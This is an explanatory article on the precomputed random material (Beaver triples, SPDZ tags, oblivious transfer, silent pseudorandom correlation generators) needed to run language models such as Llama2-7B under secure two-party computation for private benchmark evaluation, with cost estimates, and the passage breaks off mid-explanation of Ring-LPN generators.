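# Precomputed randomness for long language-model outputs under secure computation

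## Why secure computation uses up random material prepared in advance

Secure multiparty computation is a branch of cryptography that lets two or more parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing them to one another. Researchers now run large language models this way: one party supplies the model, another supplies the prompt, and the two exchange random-looking numbers to compute the answer. This takes a lot of resources, and some of the work happens before anyone sends a prompt. Many of the protocols use specially prepared random numbers, each of which can be used only once, and larger computations need more of them. An answer of a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) can require terabytes of these numbers.

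### A secret model and a secret test

Suppose a developer has a proprietary model and a rival has written a private test. The developer will not share the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up. The rival, or an evaluator acting for it, wants to keep the questions secret because the developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some questions call for answers thousands of tokens long.

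Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the same problem between evaluators and AI companies. If evaluators test a model through the company's ordinary interface, the company can see every prompt in plain text. Companies hardly ever hand over the weights, and as far as Trask, Messing and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. They instead ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can prove to others which code it runs. This works as long as the chip maker and the cloud provider do not collude.

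*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) proposed using cryptography to score a secret model on a secret test, so that the seller cannot fit the model to the test and the buyer cannot fit the test to the model. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, tried this on Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with competing companies' internal benchmarks in mind. They ran the model on 5,153 test items, splitting the computation between two machines. Each item took about 12 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds on one trusted machine, and the full run generated roughly 199,000 GB of traffic, or 39 GB per item. Only the weights and the questions stayed secret, since both sides knew the model's architecture.

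### Sharing a secret

Most of these protocols start from additive secret sharing. To share a number x, its owner picks a random whole number x₀ between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1, keeps it, and sends the other party x₁ = x − x₀ mod 2ⁿ. "Mod 2ⁿ" means that values wrap around to 0 on reaching 2ⁿ, as they do in a 64-bit processor's arithmetic when n = 64. The two shares add up to x mod 2ⁿ, but either share alone looks like a random number and reveals nothing about x.

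Adding shared values requires no messages between the parties and uses up no random material. If the developer holds x₀ and y₀ and the evaluator holds x₁ and y₁, the developer computes x₀ + y₀, the evaluator computes x₁ + y₁, and the two results are shares of x + y. Multiplying a shared value by a number that both parties know also needs neither messages nor random material.

Multiplying two secrets is where the trouble starts. Written out in shares, the product is

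xy = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁

and while the developer can compute x₀y₀ and the evaluator x₁y₁, the two middle terms each combine a number that only the developer holds with one that only the evaluator holds. Neither can send its share across without giving the secret away. A language model consists largely of such products, weights times numbers that come from the prompt.

### Beaver's multiplication

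*Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992) introduced the standard remedy, which is to do the hard multiplication in advance on random numbers rather than the real inputs, and correct the result afterwards.

Suppose a dealer whom both parties trust has picked random a and b, computed c = ab, and given each party a share of all three. These shared values are a Beaver triple, the simplest example of correlated randomness, or "material". Correlated randomness consists of random values that different parties hold and that satisfy a fixed relation. To multiply x by y, the parties then do the following.

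1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. They exchange the results and add them up, so that both now know d = x − a and e = y − b. Cryptographers call this opening d and e.
2. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product is xy = (a + d)(b + e) = ab + db + ea + de = c + db + ea + de.
3. Both parties know d and e, and they hold shares of a, b and c. Each multiplies its share of b by d and its share of a by e, and adds its share of c. One of them also adds de. They now hold shares of xy.

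Opening d is safe because a is uniformly random: whatever x is, d is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The random number acts as a mask. (Some protocols add the mask instead of subtracting it, which makes no difference.)

When n = 6, numbers wrap around at 64, and the example fits in a small table. The developer's weight is 7 and the evaluator's number is 5.

| Value | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Sum mod 64 |
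|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| y | 12 | 57 | 5 |
| a | 33 | 51 | 20 |
| b | 40 | 33 | 9 |
| c = ab | 13 | 39 | 52 |
| d = x − a | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| e = y − b | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| xy | 53 | 46 | 35 |

The developer's last entry is 13 + 51·40 + 60·33 + 51·60 = 7,093, which leaves a remainder of 53 when divided by 64. The evaluator's is 39 + 51·33 + 60·51 = 4,782, which leaves 46. The remainders add up to 99, which is 35 mod 64, the product of 7 and 5.

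### One mask, one secret

Suppose the parties save effort and use a = 20 again to mask another secret, x′ = 9. They opened 51 the first time and now open 53. Anybody who has both numbers can subtract them and learn that the secrets differ by 2, because the mask drops out:

(x′ − a) − (x − a) = x′ − x

If the evaluator masked two test questions with the same random numbers, the developer could work out the difference between the questions at each position. Zeros would show where the two agree, and if one question leaked, the developer could work out the other. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for secure language-model inference, therefore draws a fresh mask for every number that passes through the network, and new masks for every run. Beaver had already compared his list of triples, which he called a "one-time table", to the one-time pad, a cipher whose key must be as long as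 the message. Similarly, the table needs one entry for every multiplication.

A mask can be reused for the same secret, however, because the opened number is the same both times and reveals nothing new. A language model's weights do not change from one token to the next, so the same mask can be used for them throughout.

### From numbers to matrices

Multiplying a matrix of p rows and q columns by a vector takes pq multiplications, so the plain method uses pq triples. This is wasteful because it masks each of the vector's entries p times. *Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) gives the general count as d₁d₂d₃ triples for multiplying a d₁ × d₂ matrix by a d₂ × d₃ matrix.

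*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) uses triples made of whole matrices instead. The parties hold shares of a random matrix A, a random vector b and their product c = Ab. They open the weight matrix minus A and the input vector minus b, then apply the formula from step 2 unchanged. *LRD-MPC* (2026) describes the same construction for any number of parties, secure as long as one of them stays uncorrupted. *SecureML* also uses the exception for repeated secrets. When the same data recur, the parties can reuse one mask A, provided that every new vector gets a new b and c.

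The table shows the number of random words each party has to store for one matrix-vector product. The last column is for 64-bit words and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Material | Words per party | 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate triples | 3pq | 403 MB |
| One matrix triple | pq + p + q | 134 MB |
| Each further vector, same matrix and same A | p + q | 66 KB |

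The drop from 134 MB to 66 KB requires whoever makes the material to plan ahead and compute every later c from the same A. A stock of independent matrix triples would not give this saving.

### Long answers

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, works in two stages, which Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026) describe for the secure setting in *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse*. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decoding, it produces the output one token at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier tokens, the model stores two vectors for each of them at every attention layer, a key (unrelated to cryptographic keys) and a value, in the key-value (KV) cache. With the cache, the attention work for the t-th token grows with t instead of t².

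During prefill, a single matrix triple with one large A covers all the prompt's tokens at a given weight matrix. Each decoding step multiplies one new vector by every weight matrix, and also multiplies the new token's numbers by every key in the cache. The material needed therefore grows with the length of the answer, which nobody knows beforehand. *FESC* (2026) gives figures for a small 12-layer model of a different design, a state-space model. A dealer would send 0.92 GB of triples for a sequence of 128 tokens and 14.73 GB for 2,048 tokens, so the material grows in proportion to the sequence length.

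### What triples cannot do

Triples handle addition and multiplication, but a language model also needs other operations. It applies activation functions between its layers. The simplest, ReLU, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions that add up to 1, requires exponentials, a division and usually a search for the largest score. Much of this work requires comparing numbers, which is awkward on shares. Whether x is negative depends on its top bit, which depends on carries and on whether the two shares wrap round when added. Neither party can tell this from its own share.

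Even ordinary multiplication has a version of this problem. Shares are whole numbers, so a system with four fractional bits multiplies each value by 16, storing 1.5 as 24 and 2.25 as 36. The product of the stored numbers is 864, which is 3.375 times 256, so the parties must drop the last four bits to get 54, which is 3.375 times 16. Mohassel and Zhang let each party truncate its own share, and proved that with high probability the result is off by at most one in the last place. Ma and colleagues group rescaling with the activation functions, as an operation that needs comparisons and corrections for wrap-around.

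For such steps the parties need other material. One option is a random number that they share both as a number and bit by bit, which lets them convert between arithmetic and logic. Another is a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts the truth tables of a small logical circuit and the other evaluates the circuit without learning the intermediate values. Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference*, measured 18.2 KB of storage for the garbled circuit of a single ReLU. By comparison, one party's part of a 64-bit triple takes 24 bytes. Many recent systems for language models instead use function secret sharing (FSS) keys, each of which is one party's half of a hidden function. All of this material can also be used only once.

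### Offline and online

A triple doesn't depend on x or y, so the parties can get their triples overnight or weeks ahead, in the offline phase. This keeps the online phase, the computation on the actual inputs, short. In *SoK*, a survey of such protocols, Sun and Makri date the clean separation of the two phases to work by Claudio Orlandi in 2009, eighteen years after Beaver's idea.

Preparing a multiplication can take far longer than carrying it out. In 2012, Damgård, Pastro and colleagues reported in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* that preparing a 64-bit multiplication for three parties took about 13 milliseconds, about 260 times as long as the 0.05 milliseconds needed to carry it out.

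Many papers on private inference nevertheless report only the online time, or assume the offline work is already done. Garimella and colleagues criticized this practice. For a fairly small image classifier, they measured 1,809 seconds offline and 243 online, so the offline work took 88% of the total time. The material for each image took 41 GB, so a client with 128 GB free can store enough for three images. In their simulation, the stored material began to run short at one request every two hours, and at one every half hour each request had to wait for its own material to be prepared. *Interflow* (2026) describes the same pattern on small devices, where the computation stops to refill the buffer whenever it is empty.

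A planned evaluation is easier to schedule than a stream of requests from a phone, because the developer and its rival can agree on a date and spend weeks preparing. The material still takes up just as much storage, though, and somebody still has to generate it. Ma and colleagues report how large their keys are and how long they take to generate, but they assume a "conceptual dealer" and leave open who that would be. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) benchmark 25 general-purpose protocols in *SoK*, but they time each protocol as a whole and leave the split between the phases to future work.

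### How badly a party may behave

De Viti and colleagues distinguish two standard assumptions about a dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false numbers.

In Beaver's multiplication, for example, suppose the developer adds some number k to its message when the parties open d. Both then work with d + k, and the formula gives them shares of (x + k)y instead of xy. The evaluator gets no sign of the error. If x is an intermediate value in the test, the developer has altered its own model's answer. A triple with a wrong c causes a similar error, so it also matters who made the triples.

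Rajore and colleagues note that the most efficient systems assume semi-honest behaviour, and the systems of Ma and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues both do. This is a strong assumption for two business rivals with a published score at stake. *Turning Lemons into Peaches* recommended protocols secure against malicious parties wherever possible. These protocols cannot stop a developer from entering a different model from the one it sells, because they accept whatever weights the developer supplies, but they can detect changes made during the computation. SPDZ, the 2012 protocol of Damgård and colleagues, does this by attaching an authentication code to every shared value.

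## SPDZ: two rivals make their own triples

SPDZ also needs no dealer. The developer and the evaluator generate their triples together, and each can detect cheating by the other while making or using them. Damgård and colleagues designed the protocol for any number of parties and proved it secure when all but one are malicious, so with two rivals, each has to trust only itself.

### A tag on every shared value

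SPDZ calculates modulo a large prime p instead of a power of two. At the start, the parties generate a random key α. Each holds one share of it, and neither knows α itself. Every shared value x has a tag, αx, which the parties also hold in shares.

The tags stay correct through the arithmetic. If αx and αy are the tags of x and y, then αx + αy is the tag of x + y. Multiplying a value and its tag by the same public number also keeps the tag correct. To add a public number e to x, one party adds e to its share of x, and each party adds e times its share of α to its share of the tag. Once d and e are public, Beaver's formula, c + db + ea + de, uses only these operations, so the product has a correct tag.

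If the developer adds k to its share of x, the correct tag changes from αx to αx + αk. The developer would therefore have to add αk to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know α. For example, if p = 101 and α = 37, an opened value of 51 has the tag 37·51 = 1,887, which is 69 mod 101. If the developer changes 51 to 54, the correct tag becomes 79, but the developer can't calculate the difference of 10 without knowing α. A guess succeeds with probability 1/p, and in practice p has 64 or 128 bits.

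This argument fails modulo 2ⁿ. A cheater could add 2ⁿ⁻¹ to x, which flips its top bit. The correct tag then changes by 0 if α is even and by 2ⁿ⁻¹ if α is odd, so the cheater can guess the change half the time. Sun and Makri describe the usual fix, which comes from a 2018 protocol called SPDZ2k and computes the tags modulo a larger power of two.

### Checking tags without giving away the key

The parties need α to check a tag, but anyone who knows α can forge tags. Damgård and colleagues therefore postpone all the checks to the end.

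1. During the computation, the parties open the masked values d and e without checking them. A false value can spoil the result, but the masks still hide the inputs.
2. At the end, they jointly draw a random number and use its powers as weights to add up everything they have opened, which gives a single number v. Each party adds up its shares of the tags with the same weights.
3. Each party commits to its total, which means that it sends the number in a sealed form that it cannot change later. It also commits to its share of the final result.
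4. They open α, then the totals, and test whether the totals add up to αv. If they don't, the parties stop and the result stays secret.

The parties cannot reuse α after opening it, so a second result would need a new key and new triples. This would be a serious drawback for a language model that reveals its answer one token at a time. Later versions avoid it, as Hasler, Krips and colleagues note in *Overdrive LowGear 2.0* (2023), because their check does not reveal the key. Each party multiplies v by its own share of α, subtracts the product from its total and commits to the difference. If the tags are right, the two differences add up to zero.

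The tags double the size of a triple, from three numbers per party to six. Damgård and colleagues proved that no protocol with this kind of protection can use much less data. If the protocol has to handle any computation of up to S operations, its offline phase must give each party an amount of data proportional to S, though the parties may be able to store it as a short seed until they need it.

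### Making a triple under encryption

To generate triples, SPDZ uses homomorphic encryption (HE), which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The scheme needs to support many additions but only one multiplication, so it takes much less computation than one that can run a whole program. Both parties can encrypt, but each holds only a share of the decryption key, so they must decrypt together. Damgård and colleagues assume this key is already in place.

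1. The developer picks random numbers a₀ and b₀, and the evaluator picks a₁ and b₁. Each sends the other its two numbers in encrypted form.
2. Both add up the ciphertexts to get encryptions of a = a₀ + a₁ and b = b₀ + b₁. They multiply these to get an encryption of ab.
3. Decrypting ab would reveal it, so each party first adds an encrypted random number of its own, f₀ or f₁. They decrypt the sum, ab + f₀ + f₁. The developer subtracts f₀ and keeps ab + f₁, while the evaluator keeps −f₁. These are shares of c = ab.
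4. They multiply the encryptions of a, b and c by an encryption of α, and split the products into shares in the same way. These are the tags. For c they need a fresh ciphertext, because the old one has used up its single multiplication. They get it by encrypting the sum they have just decrypted and subtracting the encrypted f₀ and f₁.

Ciphertexts of this type contain small random errors, called noise, which grow with every operation and make decryption fail if they get too large. A malicious party could send a ciphertext with too much noise, so each party attaches a zero-knowledge proof to show that its ciphertext is well formed without revealing what is in it.

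One ciphertext holds about 12,000 numbers, so a single pass through these steps makes thousands of triples. Damgård and colleagues measured an average of 13 milliseconds per multiplication over such batches, or 77 triples per second, for three computers on a local network. They compared the security level to that of 1,024-bit RSA, which is too low by today's standards.

### Sacrificing one triple to test another

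The joint decryption in step 3 keeps the numbers secret, but a cheater can shift the decrypted result by an amount Δ of its choice. The parties then hold c = ab + Δ. The tag check cannot catch this because the parties compute the tag from the wrong c, so the tag matches it.

SPDZ therefore uses up a second triple, f, g and h, where h should equal fg but may be off by Δ′. After making both triples, the parties jointly draw a random number t. They open ρ = ta − f and σ = b − g, and then compute and open

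tc − h − σf − ρg − σρ

Since ta = ρ + f and b = σ + g, the product tab equals fg + σf + ρg + σρ. The correct parts cancel, leaving tΔ − Δ′. This is zero if both triples are correct. If either is wrong, at most one value of t makes it zero, and the cheater had to choose Δ and Δ′ before learning t. The chance that the cheater passes the check is again at most one in p.

The parties keep the first triple and throw the second away. They have opened b − g, so using both triples would be as unsafe as using one mask for two secrets. The parties therefore make two triples for every one they use.

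### What a cheater can still do

A failed check ends the run, and Damgård and colleagues' protocol does not identify the culprit. With only two parties, the honest one knows who cheated but cannot prove it to anyone else. Either party can also stop sending messages. A new attempt needs new triples, so a party that aborts late can waste all the work of preparing the old ones.

The end of the run is the most vulnerable point because one party has to open its share of the result last. If the developer goes last, it can read its score and, if it dislikes the result, withhold its share and claim that the connection failed. The parties could agree to open the score to the evaluator alone, but then the developer would have to trust a rival to report it truthfully.

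### Oblivious transfer instead of encryption

*MASCOT* (2016) keeps SPDZ's online phase but makes the triples with oblivious transfer (OT). In an OT, a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets the one it chooses. The sender doesn't learn the choice, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

Two parties can multiply their numbers this way with one OT for each bit. Suppose the developer has 5, which is 101 in binary, and the evaluator has 7. The evaluator picks random numbers 20, 31 and 44. For the lowest bit it offers 20 or 20 + 7, for the next 31 or 31 + 14, and for the highest 44 or 44 + 28. The developer takes the second message where its bit is 1 and the first where it is 0, so it receives 27, 31 and 72. Its share is their sum, 130. The evaluator's share is minus the sum of its random numbers, −95. The two shares add up to 35, the product of 5 and 7.

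A triple requires two such products, a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, so 128-bit numbers take 256 OTs before any tags or checks. Ordinary OTs are far too slow, at about 10,000 per second according to the slides for *MASCOT*. OT extension uses a small number of them to produce many more with operations that take little compute, and reaches 7 million per second on a 1 Gbit/s link.

The evaluator can cheat more subtly by corrupting only the second message of one OT. The check then fails if the developer's bit is 1 and passes if it is 0, so a pass reveals one bit of the developer's number. *MASCOT* makes several triples that may have leaked and combines them at random into one, so the leaked bits reveal less about the final triple. With the checks, making a triple takes about three times as much work as making a semi-honest one with tags.

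Sun and Makri report that *MASCOT* generates triples at least 72 times as fast as the original SPDZ. The original's rate was 77 triples per second, so *MASCOT*'s would be at least roughly 5,500. At that rate, a 1 Gbit/s link could carry at most about 180 kilobits per triple in each direction.

### Cheaper encryption

Overdrive (2018) went back to homomorphic encryption. It has one version for many parties and another, LowGear, for a few. LowGear has no joint key and never multiplies two ciphertexts. To multiply a by b, the developer encrypts a under its own key and sends the ciphertext to the evaluator. The evaluator multiplies the ciphertext by its unencrypted b, subtracts an encrypted random r and sends the result back. The developer decrypts the result to get ab − r, and the evaluator keeps r. This needs only a weaker form of encryption, which has smaller ciphertexts.

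For two parties, Sun and Makri report that LowGear is six times as fast as *MASCOT* on a local network and twenty times as fast over a long-distance connection. The larger gap on the slower link suggests that *MASCOT*'s speed is limited mainly by the amount of data it sends.

LowGear still sacrifices triples, which by Hasler and colleagues' count adds 80 to 100% to the traffic. Their LowGear 2.0 removes this step by changing how the parties tag c. In LowGear, the parties compute c and then tag it, so a cheater can alter c in between. In LowGear 2.0, they tag b first, then multiply the same encrypted a by b to get c and by αb to get αc. Anyone who shifts c by Δ must now also shift αc by αΔ, which requires knowing α.

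Hasler and colleagues compared LowGear and LowGear 2.0 for 128-bit numbers on one core of an Intel i7-10700K desktop processor. LowGear made 10,283 triples per second with 14.1 kilobits of traffic per triple, and LowGear 2.0 made 25,778 with 6.9 kilobits per triple. The original Overdrive measurements were higher because they used eight threads. Making triples is still the slow part. Of the four neural networks Hasler and colleagues tested, the one with the most traffic took 292 seconds on a simulated local network, including 7.5 seconds for the online phase.

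Most of these protocols work modulo a prime, whereas the language-model systems in the previous section mostly work modulo powers of two, which suit ordinary processors better. Sun and Makri describe Multipars (2023), which adapts the ideas of LowGear 2.0 to powers of two and needs 8 to 30 times less traffic per triple than SPDZ2k. The newest protocol in their comparison, Coral (2024), requires an honest majority, which two rivals don't have if either cheats.

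### Whole matrices

The same exchange works when a and b are matrices. Hasler and colleagues multiplied two 128 × 128 matrices, which takes about 2.1 million ordinary multiplications, on one core of an AMD EPYC 7443 server processor. They simulated a local network with a 10-millisecond delay. Generating and using the matrix triple took 8.54 seconds and 9.44 MB of traffic per party. An earlier method with stronger encryption took 36.1 seconds and 15.41 MB, and LowGear with ordinary triples took 128 seconds, though both timings come from an older paper and probably from different hardware. Over a slower link with a 35-millisecond delay, LowGear took almost 25 minutes and LowGear 2.0 took 9.13 seconds.

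The saving in traffic depends on the shapes of the matrices. For a u × v matrix times a v × w matrix, each party sends 3uv + vw + 2uw encrypted numbers. If the first matrix holds u tokens, one per row, and the second holds the model's weights, the weight term, vw, does not depend on the number of tokens. With a single token, this term makes up nearly the whole total, so each party sends about one encrypted number per weight, compared with six for an ordinary triple. With many tokens, the same vw numbers serve all of them, so each party sends less per token.

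The tokens do not have to exist at the same time. Since the weights can keep the same mask, the parties can prepare a matrix triple with 128 rows of random numbers and use up one row for each token the model produces. They only have to decide the number of rows beforehand.

### Batches and files

Hasler and colleagues built their protocol into MP-SPDZ, an open-source framework for this kind of computation. According to its *Preprocessing* documentation, MP-SPDZ by default makes a new batch of material whenever its store is empty. Time and traffic therefore rise in jumps. Some protocols use a fixed batch size, which can be as large as a million, so a short computation may generate material that it never uses.

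The parties can also make the material separately from the online phase, which then reads it from files. A file of triples lists a, b and ab for each triple, each as a share of the value followed by a share of the tag. A 128-bit number takes 16 bytes, so a triple takes 96 bytes per party. MP-SPDZ also includes a program that writes such files insecurely, without running the protocol between the parties, which is useful for timing the online phase on its own.

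According to MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started* guide, the framework does not offer homomorphic encryption modulo a power of two, so LowGear users have to work modulo a prime.

### One token of Llama2-7B

Llama2-7B has about 6.5 billion weights in its transformer blocks, and each is used in one multiplication per token. Dividing this count by the rates above gives the estimates in the table. They cover only multiplications by the weights, and the rates come from different hardware. The first row is for 64-bit numbers and three parties, and the *MASCOT* row is calculated from the 72-fold speed-up rather than measured directly.

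| Method | Multiplications per second | Traffic per multiplication | Time per token (estimate) | Traffic per token (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDZ, 2012 | 77 | not reported | 2.7 years | – |
| *MASCOT* | about 5,500 | up to 180 kbit | 14 days | up to 150 TB |
| LowGear, one core | 10,283 | 14.1 kbit | 7.3 days | 11.5 TB |
| LowGear 2.0, one core | 25,778 | 6.9 kbit | 2.9 days | 5.6 TB |
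| LowGear 2.0, matrix triples for 128 tokens, one core | 246,000 | 36 bits | 7.4 hours | 29 GB |

For the last row, the weights fill about 397,000 blocks of 128 × 128, each of which needs one matrix triple. One core would take 39 days to make enough triples for 128 tokens. Bigger blocks would reduce the traffic further but barely save time. Hasler and colleagues needed 67 minutes for a product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which works out at 6.8 hours per token instead of 7.4.

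If the parties prepared matrix triples for only one token, the traffic would be about 0.6 TB by the formula above. That is a ninth of what ordinary triples need, but about 20 times the traffic per token of preparing triples for 128 tokens together.

Storage falls in a similar way. Ordinary triples, at 96 bytes each, would take 624 GB per party for a single token. Matrix triples in the same format would take 624 GB for all 128 tokens, or 4.9 GB per token.

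More processors would shorten the wait, because triple generation is easy to split among them and Hasler and colleagues expect the rate to grow in proportion to the number of threads. If so, 64 cores could make the ordinary triples for one token in 66 minutes, but they would need a connection of more than 11 Gbit/s. With matrix triples, the same cores would take about seven minutes per token and use less than 0.6 Gbit/s, which two companies could manage over an ordinary business connection. The 128 tokens would then be ready in about 15 hours.

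But matrix triples don't help with activation functions. Hasler and colleagues count 122 ordinary triples for one ReLU, plus some shared random bits. In their estimate for ResNet-50, an image classifier, ReLUs accounted for more than 90% of the traffic. Llama2-7B applies an activation function 11,008 times in each of its 32 blocks. If these were ReLUs, one token would need another 43 million triples and add about 37 GB of traffic, more than all the products with the weights. Llama2-7B actually uses SiLU, a smooth curve that is harder to compute from shares than ReLU.

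## Silent generation: storing seeds instead of triples

To make triples with the protocols above, the two parties exchange gigabytes of data and then keep the results on disk until the run. A pseudorandom correlation generator (PCG) reduces both the communication and the storage. The parties first run a short protocol that gives each of them a seed, typically a few kilobytes to a few megabytes long. Later, each expands its seed into a long list of random-looking numbers without sending anything, which is why cryptographers call the method "silent". Together, the two lists satisfy a fixed relation, such as c = ab, although neither party has seen the other's list.

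An ordinary pseudorandom generator can't do this on its own. It can expand a short key into one party's shares of a and b, because those are independent random numbers, but the shares of c depend on what both parties hold. A PCG has to build this dependence into the seeds without letting the developer learn anything from its seed about the evaluator's list beyond the relation itself.

### Oblivious transfers from a sparse secret

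Boyle, Couteau and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Two-Round OT Extension and Silent Non-Interactive Secure Computation*, built and timed such a generator for OTs. Suppose the developer is the sender and the evaluator the receiver. The developer has one secret number x for the whole batch and a random number v for each OT. Its two messages are v and v ⊕ x, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives a 1 in each binary position where two numbers differ and a 0 elsewhere. The evaluator has a random choice bit for each OT and gets v if the bit is 0 or v ⊕ x if it is 1. Both parties can then hash their messages to remove the fixed difference x.

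1. The evaluator picks a secret list of N bits, nearly all of them 0. Such a list is called sparse.
2. The parties obtain N numbers each. Their numbers agree wherever the secret bit is 0 and differ by x wherever it is 1.
3. Both multiply their lists by the same public matrix, which combines the N entries into a smaller number n. The evaluator does the same with its secret bits, and the results are its choice bits.

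Without the third step, the developer could guess that every choice bit is 0. This step relies on a form of the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, under which the mixed bits look random to anyone who knows the matrix but not the sparse list.

### A toy example

Take N = 8, n = 4 and x = 9. The evaluator puts one 1 in each half of its list.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
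| Evaluator's secret bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer's numbers | 3 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluator's numbers | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 4 |

At position 2, the developer has 12 (1100 in binary) and the evaluator has 12 ⊕ 9 = 5 (0101).

The numbers in each half come from a tree. The developer uses a pseudorandom generator to expand one random number into two nodes, left and right, and then expands each node into two leaves, which gives 3, 12, 7 and 10. The evaluator needs every leaf except 12.

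1. In a first OT, the developer offers the left node and the right node. The evaluator takes the right one and expands it into 7 and 10.
2. In a second OT, the developer offers 3 ⊕ 7 = 4, which combines the left leaf of each pair, and 12 ⊕ 10 = 6, which combines the right ones. The evaluator takes 4 and removes the 7 to get 3.
3. The developer sends 3 ⊕ 12 ⊕ 7 ⊕ 10 ⊕ x = 11. The evaluator removes the three leaves it knows, which leaves 12 ⊕ x = 5.

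The OTs hide the evaluator's choices, so the developer doesn't learn which leaf is missing. Each additional level doubles the number of leaves and requires only one more OT.

Finally, the parties combine the positions that the public matrix specifies.

| Positions combined | Developer's two messages | Evaluator's choice bit | Evaluator's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 1 and 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 7 | 4 and 13 | 0 | 4 |
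| 3, 5, 7 | 3 and 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 12 and 5 | 0 | 12 |

This toy version would be useless in practice because the developer could try all 16 possible secret lists. To make 10 million OTs with 128-bit security, Boyle and colleagues use a list of 20 million bits with 116 ones, each in its own block. A block has about 172,000 positions, so its tree has 18 levels, and the parties need roughly 2,100 OTs to make 10 million. By the same count, the evaluator's seed takes about 35 KB and the developer's less than 2 KB, and each expands to 160 MB.

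Generating the 10 million OTs used 127 KB of traffic, compared with 160 MB for standard OT extension. With four threads, it took 2.4 seconds on a 10 Gbit/s link and 2.8 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. Standard OT extension took 0.27 seconds on the fast link and 129 seconds on the slow one, so the silent method saves time only when bandwidth is scarce.

As in *MASCOT*, a malicious developer can send a false message and learn from whether the evaluator's check fails, here something about the position of a 1. Boyle and colleagues limit the leak to about one bit on average and assume that LPN remains hard after it. With this check, the fast-link time rose only to 2.7 seconds. Only the short setup needs checking, because each party does the expansion privately and a mistake there corrupts only that party's own numbers.

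### Ferret: each batch starts the next

The 2019 protocol spends most of its computing time multiplying by the large matrix. *Ferret* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2020) makes this step much faster by using a different form of LPN. It starts with a short list of k fully random bits and stretches it with a public matrix, so that each stretched bit combines only ten entries of the list. It then flips a few of the stretched bits. Without the flips, linear algebra would quickly expose the pattern in the stretched bits.

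The drawback is that the parties need about k finished OTs to begin with. Yang and colleagues therefore reserve part of each round's output to start the next. The parties first create about 48,000 OTs with standard OT extension and expand them to 610,000. From these they make 10.8 million, set aside some 600,000 for the next round, and have 10 million to use. The one-time setup takes less than a quarter of a second on any link faster than 100 Mbit/s.

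In the main round, k is 589,760 and there are 1,319 errors among the 10.8 million bits. The simplest attack is to pick 589,760 of the bits, hope none has an error, and solve for the short list. This works about once in 1.4 × 10³² tries, and each try requires solving a system of equations with 589,760 unknowns. Yang and colleagues chose the numbers so that every attack they knew of would need at least 2¹²⁸ operations.

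With five threads and a 50 Mbit/s link, Ferret generates one OT every 22 nanoseconds, including the work of protecting against malicious parties, and sends 0.44 bits per OT. The 2019 protocol takes 210 nanoseconds per OT on the same machines. Ferret is also faster than standard OT extension on a 5 Gbit/s link, taking 19 nanoseconds per OT compared with 34.

These figures assume "regular" noise, with exactly one error in each block, as in the toy example. If the errors can fall anywhere, which is a safer assumption, Ferret needs 33 nanoseconds and 0.73 bits.

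Ferret, by Yang and colleagues, merges setup and expansion into a single protocol. Unlike the 2019 protocol, it therefore doesn't give the parties seeds that they can store and expand months later. Ferret mainly saves traffic. Each party keeps about 10 MB of OTs between rounds.

### Multiplying large numbers

Two random OTs in opposite directions give a triple for single bits without any more messages. This suits comparisons, which consist of operations on bits. A triple for 64-bit numbers takes 128 OTs, and the parties have to adjust each random OT to the numbers they want to multiply. By a rough count, the adjustments take at least 4 kilobits of communication per triple, so the traffic again grows with the number of triples.

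In 2020, Boyle, Couteau and colleagues, in *Efficient Pseudorandom Correlation Generators from Ring-LPN*, avoided this by replacing the lists of bits with polynomials. The developer picks two secret polynomials, e₀ and f₀, in which nearly every coefficient is 0, and the evaluator picks e₁ and f₁. With a public random polynomial a, they compute

x₀ = ae₀ + f₀ and x₁ = ae₁ + f₁

Ring-LPN is the assumption that x₀ and x₁ look random. Their product is

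x₀x₁ = a²e₀e₁ + a(e₀f₁ + f₀e₁) + f₀f₁

and every product of secrets on the right is again sparse. For example, 3X² + X⁵ times 4X + 2X⁷ is 12X³ + 4X⁶ + 6X⁹ + 2X¹², which has only four terms however long the polynomials could be. The seeds contain a pair of FSS keys for each term, which hide a function that is zero everywhere except at one exponent. The parties expand the keys into shares of the sparse products, multiply these by a², a or 1, and add them up. They now hold shares z₀ and z₁ of x₀x₁.

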